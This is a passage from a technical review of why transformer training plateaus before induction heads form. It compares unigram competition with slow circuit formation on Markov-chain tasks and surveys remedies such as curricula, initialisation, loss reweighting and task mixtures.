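Repetition in the data shortens the plateau in two ways. If the relevant vector appears B times in the sequence, uniform attention already gives it B times the weight, which shortens the plateau by a factor of B. If the same vector is the relevant one in a fraction p of training sequences, the model learns the function for that vector first. Attention then improves sooner, which helps with all other vectors. This shortens the plateau by a factor of √(p²d + (1 − p)²), which is about four for d = 64 and p = 0.5. The second kind of repetition helps only for a while, because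 learning is slower later.

The exact rule does not carry over to full transformers, although longer sequences still led to longer plateaus. With two layers, four heads and the Adam optimiser, the plateau's length grew as T^0.80 and d^1.29. Training with plain gradient descent took substantially longer, and the time it took depended more strongly on the difficulty of the task.

Zucchet and colleagues also studied a recall task that requires an induction head. The model reads key-value pairs, then sees one key again and must give its value. The plateau lengthened with the number of pairs to the power 2.25 and with the vocabulary size to the power 0.79. They suggest that the first exponent is high because two attention layers have to learn at once and their delays multiply. Both layers learned their patterns at the same time, and the model improved in a single sudden step.

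In this task, repeating the relevant key within the sequence made learning up to four times faster, and favouring some keys across sequences made it up to twice as fast. But too much repetition taught the models shortcuts, such as choosing the most frequent value in the sequence, which works whenever the key appears at least twice. With heavy repetition, accuracy on sequences without repeats began to improve only late in training.

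This is close to the question about unigrams, because repetition gives the induction head a stronger signal but also makes a frequency-based shortcut useful. With moderate repetition, the stronger signal mattered more and the models learned the general solution sooner, but with heavy repetition they relied on strategies that did not generalise. A frequency signal can therefore accompany faster or slower learning of the general solution, depending on what else changes with it.

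The Markov task already contains plenty of repetition, since the current token has appeared about N/k times in a sequence of N tokens with k states. The second layer therefore has many positions it can find, while the first layer must pick out one previous token among up to N. If longer sequences prolong the plateau, the main cause should therefore be the first layer's uniform attention. This agrees with the analysis by Gibson and colleagues, in which the signal for the second layer is weak because the first layer gives the previous token only a small share of its attention.

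### The prediction that separates the two explanations

Removing the unigram signal usually strengthens the bigram signal too, so both explanations predict a shorter plateau. Their predictions differ when the unigram signal is weakened and the bigram signal stays the same. The plateau should then last about as long if the circuit is simply slow to form, but shorten if the unigram solution competes with it. If there is competition, the plateau that remains without any unigram signal is the time the circuit needs to form on its own.

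The repaired version of the preprint's experiment, which varies π but not the distribution of λ, would be a fairly precise test. One group of models would train with π fixed at 0.5, and another with π spread evenly between one third and two thirds. Under the theory of Gibson and colleagues, the second layer's drift would differ by only 4% between the groups, and the first layer's would not differ at all. A clearly larger difference in plateau length would be evidence of competition.

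Finding no difference would be less informative, because this design allows only a weak unigram signal, and a stronger signal might interfere more. The 4% figure also assumes plain gradient descent, so the test should use both that and AdamW.

| Test | If the circuit is slow to form | If the unigram solution competes | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight-state chains | Plateau remains | Plateau shrinks | Plateau remained, length not given |
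| Doubly stochastic chains only | A wait, shorter because the bigram signal is stronger | A shorter wait | One sudden drop after a wait |
| Unigram-only chains added to doubly stochastic ones | Bigrams at about the same point, or sooner | Bigrams later | Later |
| Different unigram signal, same bigram signal | Almost no change | Longer plateau with more unigram signal | No published result |

There is strong evidence that slow circuit formation contributes to the plateau. Training still plateaus when the unigram signal is tiny or absent, and attention produces similar plateaus in a task where a partial solution gives almost no benefit. The evidence for competition comes mainly from the mixture experiment, which still lacks its control with uniformly random sequences.

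No experiment so far measures how much of the plateau on ordinary chains each cause explains.

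## Choosing a way to shorten the plateau

Reaching the bigram solution sooner does not require knowing what causes the plateau. The simplest option is to train only on doubly stochastic chains, though the final loss is slightly higher. Other options change the order of the data, the optimiser or starting weights, the loss function, or the mix of tasks. Most of the evidence for these comes from proofs about simplified models or experiments on related tasks.

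### Changing the data partway through training

In the preprint, Edelman and colleagues prove that two steps of gradient descent can take their minimal model to the bigram strategy if the data changes between the steps (Proposition A.3). The schedule is for two-state chains and sequences of length t:

1. Take one step on ordinary chains, whose two staying probabilities are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. The learning rate is of order 1/t².
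2. Take one step on symmetric chains, whose shared staying probability lies between ½ − ε and ½ + ε. The learning rate is of order 1/t, and a weight decay of 1 erases the old weights as the new gradient comes in.

As in the earlier two-step calculation, the first step moves W towards the identity, and the second uses that change to train v. Weight decay then removes the constant part of W, which implements the unigram strategy, so the schedule uses token frequencies only while they help align the second layer.

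The narrow range in step two keeps the first layer from attending to the wrong tokens. If the staying probability can take any value, the token three steps back gets 60% as much pull as the previous token. With ε = 0.1, it gets about 2% as much.

But a narrow range also leaves very little to learn. With ε = 0.1, knowing the transition table lowers the loss by only about 0.007 nats compared with uniform guessing, and having to estimate the table from 100 tokens raises it by about 0.01 nats. The bigram strategy would do slightly worse than uniform guessing, so a schedule for real transformers would need a wider range.

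The proof has other gaps. The preprint's main text says the first learning rate must be larger, but the appendix and the derivation make the second larger by a factor of t. The main text also applies weight decay only to the second layer, but the result needs it in the first layer too, because the equal starting weights in v would otherwise swamp the previous token's weight. Finally, the proof drops terms of order 1/t from v. Each score can include as many as t of these terms, so together they could leave a unigram component about as large as the bigram one.

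The preprint reports no experiment with this schedule, but curricula have worked on a related problem. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Capability and Interpretability of Transformers on Multi-Task Recurrence*, trained transformers on number sequences in which a fixed rule computes each number from the previous few, modulo 127. In one experiment, each sequence followed one of two rules and had some numbers hidden, and the model had to infer which rule applied. Models trained on everything at once did not generalise within 1,200 epochs. Adding the second rule later, or hiding numbers only after the model had learned both rules, brought test accuracy above 98%.

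The paper reports that, with no numbers hidden, four-layer models learned ten rules when the rules were introduced one at a time, but stalled at three or four when trained on all the rules jointly. Each change of data temporarily lowered accuracy on what the model had already learned. These curricula kept the old rules in the training data, whereas the two-step schedule drops ordinary chains altogether.

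One could test the idea on the Markov task by switching from ordinary to symmetric chains at several points on the plateau and comparing the results with training on symmetric chains from the start. Switching could save only a limited amount of training time, because ordinary chains mainly strengthen the second layer's earliest signal. Returning to ordinary chains at the end might recover the lower final loss.

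### Larger steps and a better start

In the minimal model, the first layer needs larger steps than the second, so an obvious change is to give its position weights a higher learning rate. According to the analysis by Gibson and colleagues, the main gain near the plateau comes from the product of the two layers' biases, so each bias grows in proportion to the other. This suggests that, under plain gradient descent, a first-layer learning rate 100 times higher would make both biases grow about 10 times faster, since the speedup is the square root of the increase.

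The benefit would probably be smaller in Edelman and colleagues' transformers, because AdamW already evens out step sizes across weights. Each attention score in these transformers is also the product of a position vector and a key computed from the token at that position, so a higher learning rate for the position vectors speeds up only one of the two factors. Larger steps would also amplify the pulls towards the wrong positions. The preprint does not test this change.

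A more drastic option is to build part of the solution into the starting weights. *Unveiling Induction Heads* (Chen, Sheen and colleagues, 2024) does this for chains in which each token depends on the previous two. The model's first layer has three heads, each of which can attend to the last three tokens. Each head starts with a weight of 3 on a different position and 0.01 on the other two, so 91% of its attention goes to that position before training begins. A feedforward layer then selects which of the copied tokens to compare. The second attention layer has a single trainable number, a, which sets how strongly it favours matching positions.

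They trained these parts separately, first the feedforward layer for 2,000 epochs, then the position weights for 50,000, and finally a for 5,000. They prove that this schedule leads to a generalised induction head when sequences are long enough. The proof requires a larger head start than the experiment used. For a model of this size, each head would have to give its own position about 99% of its attention.

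This design replaces the natural phases of learning with imposed ones, but it does not remove the plateau. For the first 52,000 of the 57,000 epochs, *a* stays near zero, so the second layer attends almost uniformly and the output stays close to the token frequencies. In the theory, the length of these two stages is inversely proportional to the starting value of *a*, which the proof assumes to be tiny. A larger starting value might shorten them, but the proof would no longer apply.

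The head start did not prevent a sudden transition either. When Chen, Sheen and colleagues trained all the parts together, the model first favoured the tokens two and three steps back. The correct pair replaced them later, and the loss then dropped sharply. The paper does not compare total training time with that of an ordinary start, so the experiments do not show that either the initialisation or the staging saves time.

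The ordinary Markov task needs only one head that attends to the previous token. In the minimal model, starting that token's weight about 4.6 above the others gives it half of the attention. On doubly stochastic two-state chains, this makes the second layer's initial signal about four times as strong. The change is easy to make, but it requires knowing in advance which position matters, and the run can't be used to study how a transformer finds that position by itself.

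### Reweighting the loss

The recurrence study by Chen, Liu and colleagues includes a direct attempt to suppress an easier solution. In these experiments, each number depends on the previous three. One rule is

q_t = q_{t−1} + q_{t−2} + q_{t−3} (mod 127).

Subtracting the same equation for q_{t−1} gives a shortcut with two terms instead of three:

q_t = 2q_{t−1} − q_{t−4} (mod 127).

Starting from 1, 2, 3, the rule gives 6, 11 and 20. The shortcut also gives 11 (2 × 6 − 1) and 20 (2 × 11 − 2), but it cannot produce the 6 because it needs four earlier numbers. It therefore becomes usable one prediction later than the full rule, which the paper calls the shortcut's delay. Other rules have shortcuts that use numbers from further back, so their delays are longer.

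Two-layer models of width 1,024 trained on 300,000 such sequences. Which solution they learned depended on the delay:

| Shortcut delay | What the models learned |
|---|---|
| 1 or 3 | The shortcut, with little progress on the full rule |
| 5 or 7 | The shortcut first, then the full rule |
| 9 or 13 | The full rule, with no shortcut phase |

With a longer delay, the shortcut gets more predictions wrong, which leaves more loss that only the full rule can remove. The boundaries are not sharp, though. To find out which formula a model used, Chen, Liu and colleagues fed it random numbers that followed no rule and fitted a formula to its predictions. They found that a model trained on a rule with a delay of 9 used the shortcut at later positions.

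They then multiplied the loss on the first prediction by 40, for rules with delays of 1 and 3. The shortcut phase disappeared, and accuracy at every position matched the full rule. In the probed model, which had a delay of 1, the fitted formula was also the full rule throughout. However, the models generalised more slowly at later positions, where the shortcut would have been easier to learn.

This shows that the loss can steer a model away from a shortcut, but not that the shortcut had been delaying the model's learning of the full rule. The extra weight also strengthens the training signal for the full rule, just as removing the unigram signal usually strengthens the bigram signal.

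Suppressing a shortcut is risky if the model cannot learn the full rule. When each number depended on the previous four, the models generalised only on rules that had a two-term shortcut. With two hidden rules of order three, they reached about 95% accuracy if at least one rule had a shortcut with a delay of 1, but failed in every configuration where both delays were longer.

The same weighting would not work on the Markov task, because the unigram strategy does not fail at one known position. By a rough calculation for two-state chains, the bigram strategy overtakes it after only about six tokens, so giving later positions more weight would change little. It might be better to weight each prediction by how much the unigram and bigram strategies disagree, given the tokens so far. Changing the mix of chains would change the best possible prediction, but weighting does not, as long as every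 weight is positive and depends only on earlier tokens. This idea is untested, and the large weights could make training noisier.

### Adding tasks that need the same circuit

Extra data can greatly shorten a plateau. In *Task Diversity Shortens the In-Context Learning Plateau*, Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2024) trained transformers to infer up to six kinds of function from examples in the input. The table gives the average number of training steps before the model left the plateau. In sparse parity, the answer is the product of two of the ten inputs, each +1 or −1, and the model has to work out which two.

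| Kind of function | Trained alone | With one other kind | With all six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 35,600 | 13,800 | 1,900 |
| Quadratic regression | 17,100 | 9,900 | 2,400 |
| Sparse parity | Over 1,000,000 | 26,500 | 2,300 |

The batch size stayed the same, so when the model trained on all six kinds of function, each kind got a sixth of the batch. The model then left the plateau on linear regression after seeing less than a hundredth as many linear regression sequences as when it trained on linear regression alone. Uneven mixtures also shortened the plateau, and mixtures had the same effect in Mamba and Hyena, two other kinds of sequence model.

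Kim and colleagues suggest that the tasks share a hard-to-learn structure, and that seeing it in several forms makes it easier to learn. To test this, they trained a model on one task until it left the plateau, then switched it to another. The second plateau was shorter than usual. They do not identify the shared structure, but it is not just an induction head, because training first on a retrieval task that an induction head solves did not significantly shorten the later plateaus.

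Unigram-only chains have much less in common with the bigram task. They reward pooling tokens, which an untrained transformer already does, and don't train it to attend to the previous token, which it still has to learn.

Regbench was an exception in the study by Kim and colleagues. Mixing it with the function tasks shortened their plateaus but not its own. Its sequences are generated by random automata, so it is probably the closest of their tasks to Markov chains, and adding regression problems to Markov training therefore seems unlikely to help. Better candidates would be tasks that need both layers of the induction head, such as chains with more states or sequences in which the model must recall what followed a repeated token, though the model can learn other shortcuts from heavy repetition.

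The amount of extra data can matter too. Chen, Liu and colleagues trained models on different fractions of the examples for two rules. A model trained on 30% of the second rule's examples generalised on that rule, but when just 5% of the first rule's examples were added, it no longer did. Training on 30% of the first rule's examples was not enough to generalise on the first rule until half of the second rule's examples were added. Their models reused a fixed training set, so generalising was harder than in the Markov task, where every sequence is new. Still, the result is a reason to try several proportions before deciding whether a kind of data helps or hurts. The experiment with unigram-only chains tried only one proportion, 25%.

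### When shorter contexts are worth keeping

Removing the unigram signal does little harm if the rows of the transition table are independent, but it is a mistake if they resemble each other. D'Angelo and colleagues study data with similar rows, using a hierarchical prior. For ordinary Markov chains, they first draw a base distribution p over tokens, then draw each row of the table around p. A parameter η sets how closely the rows follow p.

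If the model knew p, its best prediction for token j after token i would be

(c_ij + η p_j) / (N_i + η).

This is a mixture of the bigram fractions and the base distribution. If the current token is rare, N_i is small and the base distribution gets most of the weight. The model is not given p, and the exact best prediction has no simple formula. However, the token frequencies in the sequence give a rough estimate of p.

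In the 15-token example from the start, the current token had appeared twice before, followed once by 0 and once by 1. With η = 5 and the token frequencies (0.2, 0.6 and 0.2) in place of p, the predicted probabilities of tokens 0, 1 and 2 are 0.29, 0.57 and 0.14. The add-one bigram formula gives 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. Token 1 gets a higher probability than under the add-one formula because it is common in the sequence, and its overall frequency is useful evidence if the rows are similar.

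An induction head can produce this mixture through e^β, the weight of a matching position relative to a non-matching one. When it averages over n positions, its output equals the formula above, with token frequencies in place of p, if

e^β = 1 + n / η.

With 100 positions and η = 5, a matching position should get 21 times the weight of a non-matching one.

D'Angelo and colleagues tested the hierarchical prior on chains with five tokens, in which each token depends on the previous two. Trained transformers clearly beat every method that added a fixed constant to the counts. A hand-built circuit with two trainable numbers, one for matches on each of the two previous tokens, did about as well as the transformers. The trained transformers gave more weight to a match on the more recent token. This fits the prior, because contexts that share that token have rows drawn around the same distribution.

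These experiments measure the models' final predictions rather than how quickly they learned, but they still matter for choosing training data. Training on doubly stochastic chains gives a model no signal to smooth its predictions towards uneven token frequencies. Before switching to such chains, one can compare the add-one bigram formula with a mixed predictor on the data the model will eventually be used on. If the mixed predictor is clearly better, the training data should keep its low-order statistics, or at least regain them before training ends.

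### Comparing the options

For the Markov task with independent rows, doubly stochastic chains are the best-supported choice, because no study has directly tested how quickly models learn this task with the alternatives. If the training data can't change, the easiest change to try is starting the first layer with extra weight on the previous token.

| Option | Evidence that it helps | Main cost or risk |
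|---|---|---|
| Doubly stochastic chains only | Faster bigram learning in transformers | Slightly higher final loss, and no signal for mixing in uneven frequencies |
| Ordinary chains, then symmetric ones | Proof for a minimal model, plus curricula on recurrence tasks | The narrow range in the proof leaves almost nothing to learn |
| Higher learning rate for position weights | Theory only | Amplifies pulls towards wrong positions |
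| Head start for the first layer, with or without staged training | Convergence proof and experiments, but no comparison of speed | Requires knowing which positions matter |
| Extra weight where the easy solution fails | Suppressed shortcuts in recurrence tasks | Slower learning at other positions, and possible failure if the full rule is too hard |
| Related tasks in the same batch | Large speed-ups for inferring functions, but none for Regbench | The wrong task, or the wrong amount of it, can slow learning |

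## Judging whether an easier solution blocks a better one in other training problems

Learning an easier solution first can speed up, slow down or prevent learning a better one. The Markov task is not enough to predict which will happen in other problems, because its two solutions share some parts of the network and may compete for others. Research on other problems has found clear cases of both help and harm.

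### Harder parts that build on easier ones

Learning an easy part of a function most clearly helps with learning a hard part when the hard part uses the same variables. *SGD learning on neural networks* (Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz, 2023) studied networks that receive d inputs, each randomly +1 or −1, and have to learn which few inputs matter and how the output depends on them.

Suppose the target is the product x₁x₂. Knowing x₁ alone doesn't help predict it, because x₂ is equally likely to keep or flip the sign, so the average of x₁ times the target is zero. If the target is x₁ + x₁x₂, that average is one, and the network can learn to use x₁ from the start. A hidden unit that already depends on x₁ can then learn to depend on x₂ through the product term.

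Abbe and colleagues measure this kind of help with a number called the leap. To find it, write the function as a sum of products and put the products in the best possible order. The leap is the largest number of new variables that any product adds to the ones before it. They conjecture that gradient descent with one fresh example per step needs about

d^max(leap − 1, 1)

steps, ignoring constants and logarithms.

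| Target | Leap | Steps, roughly | With 100 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁x₂ | 2 | d | 100 |
| x₁ + x₁x₂ | 1 | d | 100 |
| x₁x₂x₃ | 3 | d² | 10,000 |
| x₁ + x₁x₂x₃ | 2 | d | 100 |
| x₄ + x₁x₂x₃ | 3 | d² | 10,000 |

For a product of two variables, adding the easy term does not change how the number of steps grows with d. For a product of three, adding x₁ cuts the number of steps by a factor of about d. Adding x₄ instead doesn't help, because the product does not contain x₄.

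The conjecture covers almost all functions of this kind. Abbe and colleagues prove a version of it for two-layer networks trained on Gaussian inputs with a modified form of gradient descent.

They also ran a simulation with 100 inputs, in which the target was a sum of products of 1, 5, 9 and 14 variables, each product containing the one before. The loss fell in steps separated by long plateaus. By the formula, the network would need about 100 times as long to learn the second product if it hadn't learned x₁ first, because it would have to find five variables at once instead of four. The loss curve alone might still make it look as though learning x₁ had trapped the network, so a plateau that follows an easier solution is not evidence that the easier solution caused it.

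In these functions, the term x₁ is part of the final answer, so the network never has to unlearn it, whereas in the Markov task the bigram strategy has to replace the unigram prediction.

### Easier examples that need the same skill

Easy examples can also make hard ones learnable. Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, studied transformers trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs instead of showing it the right ones. In their main task, the model reads the links of two separate chains of n points, along with a starting point. It then names points one at a time until it reaches the end of a chain, and gets a reward only if that chain is the one it started on.

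Before training, the model sometimes jumps to an unrelated point, after which it is equally likely to finish on either chain. Suppose it jumps 10% of the time and otherwise moves one step forward. From three steps away, it finishes on the right chain about 86% of the time, so jumping less often would clearly raise its reward. From 50 steps away, it succeeds 50.3% of the time, which is almost exactly chance, and jumping slightly less often would barely change the reward.

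Ran-Milo and colleagues prove two results for a one-layer transformer that starts with a slight preference for moving forward:

- If a fixed share c of the training examples start within a constant distance of the end, the model learns to move forward with probability at least 1 − ε in time of order n²/(cε²). It can then solve examples that start at any distance.
- If every example starts at least a fixed fraction of the chain away from the end, the model's behaviour barely changes for a time that grows exponentially with n.

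The proof of the positive result requires a gap between the easy and the hard examples, but in experiments the model also learned without one.

They found a similar pattern when they trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a general-purpose language model, to solve systems of arithmetic equations:

| Training problems | Accuracy on problems of complexity 15 |
|---|---|
| Complexity 15 only | 52.9% |
| Even mix of complexities 1 to 15 | 96.2% |
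| Even mix of complexities 1 to 10 | 91.6% |

The last model solved most of the hard problems without having trained on any that complex, but training only on very simple problems did not work. Simple problems still helped when Ran-Milo and colleagues held fixed the number of difficulty levels, the share of the hardest problems and the training budget, so the benefit did not come just from more varied data.

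This evidence concerns easier examples, not an easier solution. Following a link is the same operation whether the end is 3 or 50 steps away, so short problems train the skill that long ones require. Unigram-only chains are also easy examples, but they don't train a model to use bigrams.

### Strategies that share one layer and compete for another

In the minimal model of the Markov task, unigram data train the second layer but do not train the first to attend to the previous token. In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025), Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues found a similar division in a two-layer attention-only transformer. Each training sequence contains two labelled images of handwritten characters, followed by a third image whose label the model has to predict. One of the labelled images always shows the same character as the third.

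Each character keeps the same label throughout training, so two strategies work. In the in-context strategy, the model finds the matching image in the sequence and copies its label. In the memory strategy, which the paper calls context-constrained in-weights learning, the model retrieves the character's label from its weights and copies that label from those in the sequence.

The model used the in-context strategy first. It gradually switched to the memory strategy between about 3 million and 20 million training sequences. The second layer hardly changed during the switch. In the first layer, the heads stopped attending to the previous token and began attending to the current token.

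To test whether the memory strategy had been slowing down learning of the in-context strategy, Singh and colleagues gave the characters new labels in every sequence, so that only the in-context strategy worked. The model then took much longer to learn it, because training got stuck on a plateau. When they inserted the second layer and output weights from the end of the original run and kept them fixed, the model learned quickly.

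The original run had used both strategies, so a repeat of the test used weights from a model trained only on data suited to the memory strategy. Weights saved after 9.8 million to 31.5 million training sequences helped a model learn the in-context strategy, but weights saved earlier or later did not.

The memory strategy could also block its rival. When Singh and colleagues took early versions of the memory-only model and trained them on the original data, the in-context strategy appeared and later faded. In later versions, where the memory strategy had fully formed, it never appeared. They call this combination of cooperation and competition "strategy coopetition", and they reproduce it with a small mathematical model:

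L = (‖a\*⊗b\*⊗c\* − a⊗b⊗c‖² + μ) × ‖d\*⊗b\*⊗c\* − d⊗b⊗c‖² + α‖a⊗d‖².

The starred vectors are the targets, and ⊗ multiplies every entry of one vector by every entry of another. Both strategies need b and c. The in-context strategy also needs a, and the memory strategy also needs d. The last term penalises having both a and d. Because d is longer, it takes more time to learn, but if μ is above zero, only the memory strategy can reduce the loss to zero. In simulations, a therefore grew first and then faded.

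If μ is zero, the strategy learned faster takes over and persists. Singh and colleagues therefore made the in-context strategy as accurate as its rival by using the same image for the match and the query, instead of two different drawings of one character. The in-context strategy then persisted.

These results make experiments that remove an easier solution from the data harder to interpret, because the easier solution can help the model learn the better one as well as compete with it. To test this in the Markov task with a similar transplant, one could copy the second layer from several points in training on unigram-only chains, keep it fixed, and train the rest of the model on doubly stochastic chains. According to the two-step calculation for the minimal model, a second layer that has begun to align on unigram data should speed up bigram learning.

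### Simple features that leave nothing else to learn

An older study of classification gives stronger evidence of harm. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, built datasets in which any one of several features is enough to predict the label. In one dataset, a single threshold on the simple feature separates the two classes. Each of the other 49 features has five bands that alternate between the classes, so using it takes four thresholds.

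The networks used only the simple feature. When Shah and colleagues shuffled all the complex features between examples, the networks still ranked the examples perfectly, but shuffling the simple feature reduced them to chance. When they removed the simple feature from the data, networks trained on the same number of examples learned the complex features and reached 100% accuracy.

Four standard image networks showed the same neglect on images that combined a handwritten digit with a photograph of a car or truck. They relied entirely on the digit, although one of them could reach 95.4% accuracy from the photographs alone.

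In one test, the simple feature could predict 95% of the labels, while each complex feature could predict all of them. Small networks still used only the simple feature and reached about 95% accuracy on new data. Tuning the learning rate, batch size, momentum and weight decay did not solve the problem.

Accuracy on the training data, however, was between 98.4% and 99.9%. The networks had probably memorised most of the examples that the simple feature got wrong, so little error remained to push them towards the complex features. In the Markov task every sequence is new, so a model can't remove the remaining error by memorising. This is one reason to expect the unigram strategy to delay the bigram strategy at most.

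Later work extends these findings. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) argues that the bias can cause harm even when the data is balanced and has no obvious shortcut, because some groups of examples are more complex for the model than others. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) rigorously define the bias and establish it for networks with one hidden layer. They note that earlier demonstrations used partly artificial data because "feature" had no general definition.

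Transformers that first rely on a shortcut can still learn the full rule later. In the recurrence study, models did so unless the shortcut got few predictions wrong.

### Suppressing an early strategy in a masked language model

Changing the data usually changes the signal for the better solution too. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) instead changed the loss to penalise one early strategy. They trained BERT, a language model that fills in hidden words using the words on both sides.

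In normal training, the loss dropped sharply between about 20,000 and 30,000 steps. At the start of the drop, some attention heads began to focus on words with a direct grammatical link to the current word, such as the object of a verb. The model's handling of grammar improved soon afterwards.

The penalty grew with attention between grammatically linked words. Reversing its sign rewarded this attention. The table gives averages over three seeds. BLiMP measures how often a model assigns a higher probability to the grammatical sentence in a pair.

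| Grammatical attention | Loss at 100,000 steps | Loss at 300,000 steps | BLiMP at 100,000 | BLiMP at 300,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal training | 1.77 | 1.55 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 1.55 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 1.76 | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| Rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 2.17 | 0.74 | 0.77 |

When Chen and colleagues kept the penalty on throughout, the loss began to drop much earlier, at about 6,000 steps. The model seems to have learned to use distant words instead. When the loss dropped, its predictions began to improve on longer passages, and it attended less to the nearest words. This suggests that grammatical attention normally holds back the other strategy. But without grammatical attention, both the final loss and the BLiMP score were worse.

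Brief suppression made grammatical attention appear sooner and more strongly, and lowered the loss at 100,000 steps by 0.02. By 300,000 steps the advantage had disappeared. The abstract's conclusion that brief suppression "improves model quality" is therefore true only of the shorter runs. The gain at 100,000 steps may also be slightly inflated, because Chen and colleagues used the same loss to choose 3,000 steps as the best of several suppression lengths.

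The timing mattered more than these small gains suggest. Removing the penalty at around 6,000 steps, just as the models were starting to use the alternative strategy, produced the worst models. Removing it later did less damage, but models that had already learned the alternative strategy could no longer go through the usual sudden rise in grammatical attention.

It is less clear why brief suppression helped. The first 3,000 steps fell within the 10,000-step warm-up, when the learning rate was still rising, and well before grammatical attention normally appears. The penalty may have changed early training in a more general way. Penalising attention between random pairs of words for the same 3,000 steps would help test this.

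### When induction heads form in language models

Language models also go through a unigram phase. *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models* (2021) reports that the predictions of four language models first approached the word frequencies of the whole training corpus and later moved away from them. In the Markov task, the relevant frequencies are those within a single sequence.

Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider studied when induction heads form in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, which appeared at the ICML conference in 2026. They found that the number of training updates needed is about

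U = e^13.26 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62),

where B is the number of sequences in a batch and C is the number of tokens in each sequence. Model size had no significant effect. Across models from 50 million to 7 billion parameters, the correlation between the predicted and observed times, measured in tokens, was 0.986.

With batches of 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens, the formula gives about 2,800 updates, or 46 million tokens. With batches of 128 such sequences, it gives about 1,300 updates, or 170 million tokens. Larger batches therefore make induction heads form after fewer updates but more tokens. Any claim that a change to the data delays induction heads needs to specify whether the delay is measured in updates or tokens.

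Models that formed induction heads earlier were not always better. With sequences of 1,024 tokens, raising the batch size above 64 made the heads form in slightly fewer updates but increased the final loss.

Repeated word pairs mainly affected how strongly the heads formed. When the researchers varied the share of passages containing such pairs, the change in timing was not statistically significant. To study repetition more closely, they generated sequences from the word-pair statistics of web text and controlled two properties:

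- **Frequency** is the share of positions where a token A appears again after an earlier A that was followed by a different token, B.
- **Reliability** is how often B then follows A again.

They measured induction heads by how much attention the best head gave to the correct earlier position. The fitted score reaches half its maximum at

reliability = 0.156 × frequency^(−0.378).

This requires a reliability of about 0.37 at a frequency of 0.1 and about 0.89 at a frequency of 0.01. The score was more than twice as sensitive to reliability as to frequency, and no heads formed at a reliability of 0.1, however often the pairs recurred. These runs tested whether heads formed but not when they formed.

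### Removing the reward for copying

The closest test of removing an easier strategy in real text concerns copying, not unigrams. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) trained billion-parameter language models for *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*. They left a token out of the loss if it completed a word pair that had already appeared in the sequence, because an induction head could predict it by copying. This excluded 31.7% of the tokens.

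The question was whether models still learn tasks where the answer has to come from knowledge, such as completing "Egypt" with "Cairo" after seeing other countries and their capitals. One hypothesis was that the sudden formation of induction heads makes this kind of learning possible.

After 5,000 steps, the normal model continued a repeated random sequence correctly 93.7% of the time, and the model trained without the reward for copying did so 13.3% of the time. A third model, trained with the same number of tokens left out of the loss at random, scored 93.5%, so having fewer tokens in the loss did not cause the low score. The mixture experiment on Markov chains has no such control.

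The harder ability appeared at about the same time with or without the reward for copying. On ordinary prompts, average accuracy over 34 tasks was 20.6% for the normal model and 19.5% for the model trained without that reward. When Şahin and colleagues kept the answer out of the examples, the normal model scored 15.1% and the other model scored 22.1%.

Strong copying was therefore not necessary for the harder ability and did not noticeably delay it. It may have lowered the normal model's accuracy on prompts where copying could not give the right answer. The main comparison uses one seed per model, so small differences could be due to chance.

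### The missing test on real text

No published study appears to have removed unigram information from a text corpus and measured when induction heads form. Aoyama and colleagues came closest by training on synthetic data with uniform token frequencies, but those runs tested only whether the heads formed, not when.

Meister, Stokowiec and colleagues (2022), in *A Natural Bias for Language Generation Models*, tried something like the reverse. They gave translation models the unigram distribution from the start by setting the output layer's bias to the logarithm of each token's frequency. On five of six datasets, these models translated better early in training than models with a standard starting bias. Their final quality was also as good or better on five of the six.

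Starting with the unigram solution did not slow these models' learning overall, and it may have left the rest of the network free to learn from context. However, Meister and colleagues measured translation quality, not when induction heads formed, and the training text still had its usual word frequencies.

Their method could be used to test, with little compute, whether having to learn the overall frequencies delays induction heads. One could train language models with and without the starting bias, using the same batch size and sequence length, and record when the heads form. If learning the frequencies causes a delay, models that start with them should form the heads sooner.

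This would not answer the question for the unigram strategy in the Markov task. A name that is rare in the corpus can be common in one document. A fixed bias can't capture that, so the model would still gain by counting tokens within each document, which is much closer to what the models in the Markov task do.

### Three questions for comparing the cases

Three questions help to compare these cases. Does the better solution reuse parts of the easier one? Does the easier one leave too little error to drive further learning? Does the easier one remain useful on the training data? The comparison is this report's own, and several of the answers are judgements.

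| Easier solution or example | Reuse? | Uses up the gradient? | Data keeps rewarding it? | Effect on the better solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy term in a sum of products | Yes, its variables | No | Yes | Faster if they share variables |
| Short problems in reinforcement learning | Yes, the same step | No, they provide it | Yes | Makes it learnable |
| Memory strategy (for the in-context one) | Yes, the second layer | Probably, once fully formed | Yes | Helps early, blocks later |
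| Simple feature in classification | Little or none | Almost completely | Yes | Blocks it |
| Grammatical attention in BERT (for the use of distant words) | Unclear | Partly | Yes | Probably delays it |
| Copying in language models | Little | No | Yes | No clear effect on timing |
| Unigram strategy in the Markov task | Partly, the second layer | Partly | Yes | Probably delays it |

The gradient question is the most useful for telling a delay from a permanent block. In the classification study, the simple feature and memorisation together left almost no training error. The unigram strategy always leaves some, about 0.08 nats on random two-state chains, so training keeps pushing the model towards bigrams. How much error must remain for the model to learn the better solution depends on the optimiser.

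An easier solution tends to help when the better one reuses parts of it. The cases in the table fit this pattern, as does the finding that training on several related tasks shortens plateaus. The question about reward doesn't distinguish these cases, because the answer is the same in every row. It becomes useful only when an experiment stops the reward partway through training.

The comparison fails most clearly on the Markov task itself. The answer about reuse suggests that learning single-token frequencies first would help bigram learning, but bigram learning came later in the mixture experiment.

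Simple answers also obscure how much timing matters. The memory strategy's second layer was useful to the competing strategy only during one part of training, and in BERT a difference of a few thousand steps determined whether suppression helped or did damage. The last column also mixes outcomes, because some studies measured learning time and others measured final accuracy.

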